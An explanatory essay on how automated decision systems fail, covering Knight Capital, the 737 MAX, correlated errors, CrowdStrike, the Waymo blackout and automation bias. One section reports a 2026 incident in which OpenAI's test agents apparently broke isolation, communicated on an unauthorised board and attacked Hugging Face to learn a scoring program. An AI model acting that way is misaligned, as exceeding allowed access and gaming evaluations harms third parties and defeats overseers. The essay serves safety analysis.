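The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old router function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

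In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer registered when an order was complete. It made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million.

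Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not pass the information to the router. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but staff did not act on them because they were not designed as alerts. One account accumulating the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

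The SEC suggests a simple control: comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would have worked even if no one knew about Power Peg. Nobody died because the program could only move money. The financial loss was large because the program could spend the firm's money directly, too fast for anyone to find the cause in time, and because completed trades are hard to undo.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar fault. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

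When the sensor works, this loop corrects the angle. MCAS lowers the nose, the measured angle falls, and MCAS stops. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Lowering the nose could not bring this reading back to normal, so MCAS kept commanding the nose down.

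The pilots were part of a second loop. They could stop each MCAS command with a switch on the control wheel that tilted the tail back, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released it. Each command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot restored only 1 degree after a full command, the tail ended that round 1.5 degrees further out of position. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

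The same aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the day before. MCAS had pushed its nose down repeatedly on that flight too, but the crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. They adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. Their notes for the engineers left out important details, including that they had used the cut-off switches, so the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

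The outcome depended on whether someone identified the cause in time. The control column shook and false warnings about speed and altitude appeared, but none named MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond had not simulated the faulty sensor with all its alarms. In Ethiopia the pilots knew about MCAS and used the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel far enough, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

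All six conditions for harm were present. The software could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, the error pushed the nose down, the cause was hidden, the pilots had only minutes to find it, the result was irreversible, and every MAX flew with the same design. Boeing's redesign, which compares the two sensors, came after the second crash. Unlike the booksellers' programs, this combination of systems included a broken part, but sensor faults are ordinary and an airliner should survive a single one.

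### Mogul's types of misbehaviour

Computer engineers have seen many of these patterns in networks and data centres. In *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006), Jeffrey Mogul, then at Hewlett-Packard's research labs, proposed a taxonomy so that engineers could look for known patterns instead of treating each one as a surprise. Six of its types appear below with simple examples.

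| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | Switching between tasks uses up the capacity to do them | A computer short of memory spends its time moving data to and from its disk |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Independent parts start to act at the same moment | Car chargers run by rival companies all switch on at 2 a.m. |
| Unwanted oscillation | The system swings back and forth | A dispatch program with old data alternately floods and empties a hospital |
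| Deadlock | Each part waits for another, so nothing moves | Four driverless cars reach a crossroads together and all give way |
| Livelock | The parts keep acting but make no progress | Two delivery robots in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction |
| Phase change | A small extra load tips the whole system into different behaviour | A few more cars turn a flowing motorway into a standing jam |

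None of the types is dangerous in itself. Four cars stuck at a crossroads are harmless unless an ambulance is waiting behind them. Thrashing and phase changes are worse for emergency services because they appear under heavy load, when the most people need help. A test on a quiet day would probably miss them.

The booksellers' case most closely matches a phase change, though it does not fit the table neatly. Their prices would have drifted down with a gain just below 1 and grown exponentially with a gain just above it. The two programs that missed their stop signal fit even less well, because their trouble began with a defect in one part. Mogul's types are a useful checklist for interactions between working programs, but an engineer who used only this list could overlook a missing signal.

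### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and called them "normal accidents". In his view, when a complex system behaves unexpectedly, the people closest to it need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time for that, so everyone must follow fixed procedures set from above. Perrow thought no organisation could do both at once.

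Knight Capital fits this description well. Its engineers improvised in a live market, where a wrong guess led to more losses within minutes. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and would have lost much less with a fixed instruction to disconnect the router first.

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin challenged Perrow with organisations that seemed to combine central control with local authority to act. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which had few serious accidents for the risks they ran. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can stop a landing. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations* and credited their safety to constant training, staff who check each other's work,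 and a culture that rewards people for reporting their own mistakes.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a series of little-known close calls, some of them caused by the safety devices themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seems to support the Berkeley group, but a clean record can come from luck when the accident is rare.

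Dulac and colleagues, who had found Perrow too pessimistic, also argue that the organisations the Berkeley group studied were less tightly coupled than the group claimed. In peacetime, for instance, a carrier can delay its flights when conditions are bad. If they are right, the good record of carriers does not refute Perrow, because carriers lack tight coupling, one of his two properties. The record does support Dulac and colleagues' advice to loosen the coupling. The carrier's method also relies on people who can see the danger and have time to act on it, and nobody had that time during the worst 14 seconds of the flash crash.

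Leveson, one of those colleagues, treats safety as a problem of control. In her STAMP model, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. The analyst looks at who or what controls each process, what information the controller receives and what it assumes about the state of the process. MCAS acted on false assumptions about the aircraft, and Knight's router acted on false assumptions about its orders. Both cases raise the design question of how a controller would detect that its assumptions are wrong.

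Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They warn that the AIs in a system could create a hazard even if every one of them operates exactly as trained. But their work covers a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves systems with several AI agents, or without any single controller, for later.

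That is a large gap, since the booksellers had no common controller. The traders of 2010 didn't have one either, but the exchange could stop every trade. Perrow's prediction seems most convincing where nobody has that power, while the evidence favours Leveson where somebody can safely halt or slow the whole system.

### When programs meet unawares

Chiodo and Müller use the term *algorithmic collision* for harmful interactions between programs that operate without information about each other, or whose owners do not know what else is running in the same environment. They compare it to a dinner where the host thinks it is rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thinks it is rude to leave food, so the host keeps serving and the guest keeps eating until someone explains the problem.

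In one example, two driverless cars from different makers crash because their rules for avoiding a collision don't match. In another, electricity companies switch on customers' car chargers and appliances at night, when demand is low. If every company calculates the same best moment, the sudden, huge load could cause a blackout, which might also cut off the communications the companies need to switch the devices off again. British grid operators can use the broadcast schedule to prepare for the surge when millions of people put the kettle on after a popular television programme, but nobody publishes a schedule for the chargers.

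Chiodo and Müller doubt that human supervisors can prevent such collisions. Some happen too fast, and others are slow but hard to see, like the decline in quality of AI models that companies train on other models' output. People may also adapt to a loop that harms them, as when a young social media user keeps watching the distressing videos that a program keeps recommending.

They propose a public register of important systems, licences for developers, and automatic shut-offs. They justify a partial register by counting the possible pairs of systems. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N. If regulators deal with half of the systems, only about a quarter of the pairs remain between the others. Dealing with 70% would take care of about 91% of the pairs.

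The calculation assumes that dealing with one system makes all its interactions safe. This is sometimes true of shut-offs, as with the book, where one seller's intervention was enough. It is much less plausible for a register. If two programs are safe together only when both owners can look each other up, registering half the systems covers a quarter of the pairs, and registering 70% covers 49%. The calculation also gives every pair equal weight, although a few pairs, such as those run by two large electricity companies, may account for most of the danger.

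Chiodo and Müller's suggestion that a shut-off at $1 million of trades per minute could have saved Knight Capital has a similar weakness. The SEC says that the firm's router handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares. If shares worth roughly $200 billion changed hands each day, the router normally traded about $5 million a minute, so the limit would have stopped it during ordinary trading. A better trigger would compare the program's output with its task, as the SEC's suggestion does. Chiodo and Müller call their work an early concept paper, and it contains no measurements of how common collisions are.

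### The attack on Hugging Face

The programs in these cases affected each other only through prices, orders or a pilot's actions. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated directly with each other. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and between 11 and 13 July a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

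METR, which evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's reading, the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers. If that is right, the agents resembled the boat that circled for points, because they pursued the score at the expense of the task, although the boat, unlike the agents, could not leave its game.

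Nobody died, and the known harm was a break-in at a company that had no part in the test. A test of hacking skill is an unusual setting, so the incident cannot show how often agents in a hospital or a control room would do anything similar. The incident matters for delegated decisions because it undermines a common assumption in safety calculations.

Suppose a hospital uses three AI agents to check each prescription, and each misses 1% of dangerous errors. If they work independently, all three will miss the same error one time in a million. If they can exchange messages and tend to adopt each other's conclusions, that could rise to as much as one in a hundred. OpenAI believed that its agents were separate. With 1,200 agents there were 719,400 possible pairs, so no person could have watched every exchange, and the source of the attack went undiscovered for more than a week. A group of agents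 that doses patients or directs ambulances could do irreversible harm in much less time.

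## The same error everywhere at once

If a program makes 10,000 decisions and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, it will make 100 errors on average. When the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more or less likely, the total will usually be within about 10 of that. Suppose instead that the program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. The average is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

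No hospital could cope with 10,000 errors at once. Such failures are hard to predict from past results, because a program that fails this way has a perfect record 99 times out of 100.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. If n decisions each have error probability p and every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is

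√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For the 10,000 decisions, this gives 10 when ρ is 0 and 995 when ρ is 1. It gives 100 when ρ is only 0.01, a correlation too small to notice by comparing a few decisions.

### Backups that share a cause

Engineers often protect against a failure by adding a second unit. A *common-cause failure* is one flaw or event that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together, such as a flood in a basement that holds both the main generator and the spare. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for this. Let Q be the probability that a unit fails, and β the share of its failures that come from causes affecting both units. Then

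P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the probability would be one in a million, so the two units fail together about 100 times as often as the designer expects.

Adding a third unit hardly helps. If the failures were independent, all three units would fail one time in a billion, but the shared causes still disable all of them about one time in 10,000. Shared causes also change the figure for the two shutdown valves that technicians test on the same day. Both valves were out of order for about one demand in 39,000, but if a tenth of their failures have shared causes, this rises to about one in 2,200.

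The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. It also needs a value for β, and joint failures are usually too rare for a good estimate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second copy of a program gives no protection against a bug, since both copies contain it. In the 1970s engineers therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

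*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

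Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and some pairs of programs with shared failures came from different universities. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student wrote a test that checked for only one of these angles. The student with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who never meet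 make mistakes in the same places.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of those outputs was the launch decision, so the 1,255 cases are not a count of wrong launch decisions. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

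Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that further testing cannot establish that programs fail independently when the software is of the most critical kind. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases. If their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion cases, and an engineer would have to run tens of billions of cases to check.

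In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common shared mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

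Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting removed the errors that only that program made, but not the errors that programs shared. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, while those that did failed about 415 times on average, nearly always on the same cases.

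### Language models that err alike

A hospital that wants a second opinion on a language model's advice might buy another model from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much such models differ by comparing over 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%.

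Models from the same company agreed more often, as one would expect, but so did accurate models from different companies. The two best models on the market may therefore be poor independent checks on each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers who both got a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count of shared errors, because two good models that both give the true answer are marked as making the same error. This could explain part of the pattern among accurate models.

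Later work on forecasting needs a similar correction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. According to the paper, some answers had probably leaked into the training data. The measure also makes some correlation inevitable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The results therefore support the claim that models from different companies share errors, but they don't provide a value of β for a hospital's safety calculation.

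### One person turned away everywhere

Shared errors can also concentrate on the same people. Suppose three emergency services each use a program that wrongly turns away 10% of callers. If the errors are independent, only one caller in 1,000 is turned away by all three. If the programs share a flaw, that share could rise to one in ten, even though each program's error rate is unchanged. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern *outcome homogenization* and defines it mathematically.

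The evidence comes mainly from hiring, where many employers buy their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US, use the same service to screen CVs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real applications that the vendor pymetrics screened. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. Very few people in the data had applied to different employers that used exactly the same model, so the study mostly concerns related models from one vendor.

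Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable, especially as all the firms were filling the same job.

A ranking for organs can do the same thing to a patient over time. If the UK's liver score underrates a patient, that patient is at a disadvantage for every liver the score allocates, because the same models calculate it each time. Other routes to a transplant then matter a great deal. Those routes accounted for most of the transplants in younger patients that NHS Blood and Transplant cited to defend the score.

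*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. A simple calculation shows how this doubt could be right. If three independent doctors each wrongly refuse 30% of patients, all three wrongly refuse the same 2.7%, while one shared program that wrongly refuses 2% shuts out fewer. A shared system therefore shuts out more patients only if its greater accuracy does not make up for the loss of second and third chances.

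### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at the same time. The update was for Falcon, a program that protects computers against attack, and it made the computers crash. Otherwise unrelated organisations lost the use of their computers on the same morning, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware, so they had data from before the update. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. In one set of connections to patient records, outages rose from an average of 6 a day to 128.

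Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the rest were donation pages, test systems and other services that were unrelated to care or that the researchers could not identify. In the larger of their two sets of scans, 58% of the outages ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days.

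The study counts lost connections and does not measure harm to patients. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations, and others may have kept working on internal systems that the scans could not detect. No algorithm made a wrong medical decision. The failure was also obvious, so staff knew at once they had to work without their computers. If an equally widespread update had slightly altered the doses a program recommended, doctors might have followed the altered recommendations for weeks.

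### The robotaxis in the dark

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car that is unsure sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than the workers could answer them.

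Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 cars operated in the area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

Remote workers were the backup when a car's software had low confidence in its decision, and the power cut overloaded them by causing this in many cars at once. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo said at a hearing in March that it employed 70 of these workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If every car sends one request an hour, 50 arrive each minute. If a blackout makes 800 cars send one every four minutes instead, the total rises to about 237 a minute, and the queue at first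 grows by almost 100 a minute. These request times are invented, but they show how a team nearly three times as large as a normal day requires can fail within minutes.

Hundreds of cars stopping at once can obstruct a city's emergency services. The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes.

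SFMTA reports no deaths or injuries from these delays, but it does not say what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance. The full effect is uncertain because city staff were too busy to record every incident, and because a blackout slows emergency services anyway. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city had records of at least four such incidents.

### The case for using the same system

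When a fleet shares a flaw, the same repair can fix every vehicle, as the Guardian essay pointed out. After the blackout, Waymo sent all its cars an update that tells them when an area has lost power, so they need to ask for confirmation less often. It also added an alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests. A single operator can also take every car off the road before trouble starts. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in November 2026 because of forecast flooding.

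Even a known flaw can be hard to repair. CrowdStrike had a corrected file, but the crashed computers could not receive it over the internet, so technicians had to go to each machine. Waymo could update its cars' software remotely but did not fully solve their problems with water. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in November cars got stuck on wet streets in San Francisco. The repair Waymo made after the blackout did not prevent a different kind of jam on 4 July. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck that day in the only parking area for the city's fireworks.

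Diversity also has drawbacks. Shape of Code puts the cost of N independent versions at about N times that of one, although AI has made programs much cheaper to write. Somebody must also maintain every version. The benefit is clearest where a disagreement between versions can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. This protects passengers from any mistake that only one program makes, but it delays some trains.

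Using different programs in different hospitals is harder to justify, because no patient is assessed by both. Suppose the best triage program misses 1% of emergencies and the second best misses 3%. If half the hospitals switch to the second, the average miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%. In return, a flaw in either program can affect only half the hospitals at once. Whether the switch is justified depends on how likely such a widespread failure is, which the miss rates don't measure.

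## Whether people catch the error

Most programs that make life-and-death decisions have a person nearby who is supposed to stop their mistakes. The invented triage program relied on its staff to catch 80% of its dangerous errors, and the number of people gravely harmed doubled when they caught only 60%. To catch an error, a reviewer has to get through three steps:

P(caught) = P(notices) × P(disagrees, given noticing) × P(can act in time)

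To catch an error, a reviewer must notice a sign that the output may be wrong, conclude that it is wrong even though the program is usually right, and act on that conclusion. Acting takes time, a means of changing the outcome and the authority to use it, so a doctor who recognises every wrong score but can't change any of them catches no errors in this sense. A reviewer who succeeds at each step four times out of five catches only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

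The formula leaves out the correct outputs that a reviewer overturns by mistake. Suppose a program is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of those errors, leaving 10. If the reviewer also reverses 3% of the 980 correct outputs, that adds 29 errors, and the total rises from 20 to 39. In this example, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than about 1% of correct outputs. A higher rate may still be acceptable if the mistaken reversals lead to more cautious decisions, such as giving a patient an intensive care bed they don't need.

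### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people the hardest part of a task, because designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator. The operator must watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does, which tends to happen in unusual conditions. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to take over if they seldom use it. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

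Rare errors are hard to notice even when someone is looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that volunteers who could correct their last answer missed far fewer rare targets, and attributed much of the problem to haste. This suggests that a second look helps, but a busy reviewer may not have time for one.

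Some evidence suggests that doctors lose skill after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

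Workload and the system's past accuracy both affect whether a reviewer notices an error and disagrees with the output. A reviewer with a long queue has less time to look for contradictory evidence, and one who has seen hundreds of good outputs has reason to doubt their own judgement when it conflicts with the next one. This trust is hard to train away because it is rational on average.

### Experiments with wrong advice

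*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

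| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study did not use a real product, and few hospitals would keep one that failed on 30% of images. The table also compares only results with right and wrong advice, so it cannot show how the same radiologists would have done with no advice.

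In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that visual explanations do not remove the effect.

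Language models write fluent prose, which might make their advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group's diagnostic score averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

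If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But the other group had good advice on the same cases, so part of the gap may be help that the group given wrong advice did not get. The trial is better evidence about training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after AI training. That may be true, but the doctors in Pakistan had such training and wrong advice still misled some of them.

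A later study suggests that cited sources help persuade doctors to accept a model's answer, even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time if none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, and 77% of the time if at least one did. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a supporting source, but only 35% of the time with one.

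Doctors were more willing to accept the model's advice, right or wrong, when a source supported it. Let q be the model's share of correct answers in disagreements where one side is right. The final answer is right in 0.77q + 0.35(1 − q) of these cases with a supporting source, and in 0.34q + 0.92(1 − q) without one. If the source caused the difference, it helps only when q is above 0.57. But the doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more favourably.

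### Where human review helped

Experiments with planted errors are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of cases and accepted it in the rest, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

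Pathologists did better still in a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The program showed them a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Only 12 of those readings were less accurate because the pathologist adopted the program's error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those slides wrong without help too. They also knew they were in a trial, which probably made them more careful than usual.

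The best evidence from outside medicine concerns child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff followed the program less often when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas a radiologist in the mammogram experiment had only the image and the program's suggestion.

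Having independent information seems to matter more for catching errors than simply having a person involved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, is consistent with this. The researchers tested whether software could tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's report, and it did little better than chance. The doctors had examined the patients themselves and apparently did not copy the report. But the test could have missed a few copied errors, and it did not measure how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong.

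A person who reviews a program's output may do better than a person working alone, but no better than the program alone. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor's, but doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. This would happen if doctors overruled the AI when it was right. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch and which correct outputs they overrule.

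### VioGén and the 95% acceptance rate

Spain's police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form of mainly yes-or-no questions about factors such as threats, injuries, weapons and jealousy. The program weighs the answers by a fixed formula and assigns a risk level, which for most of its history was negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines measures such as phone calls and patrols, and how soon the police reassess the case. Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger than it indicates.

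Police officers accept about 95% of the program's risk scores, according to both an external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) and a New York Times investigation, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* by Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024). The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the program rated as low risk after her husband beat her in January 2022. He killed her seven weeks later. Of 98 killings in a judicial review, 55 followed a rating of negligible or low risk.

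The acceptance rate alone does not prove that officers defer too much. Officers would accept 95% of the program's scores if it misjudged 5% of women and they corrected exactly those cases, but also if it misjudged 20% and they corrected only a quarter of the mistakes. To tell these situations apart, somebody would have to record each officer's own judgement before the score appears, then compare the judgement and the score with what happens later.

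The 55 killings are also compatible with a useful score. If 80% of women receive one of the two lowest ratings and 56% of the killings occur among them, women with higher ratings are still about three times as likely to be killed. The real difference could be larger, because police protection presumably prevents some killings among women with high ratings. But even if the score is informative, most of the women who are killed may have had little protection.

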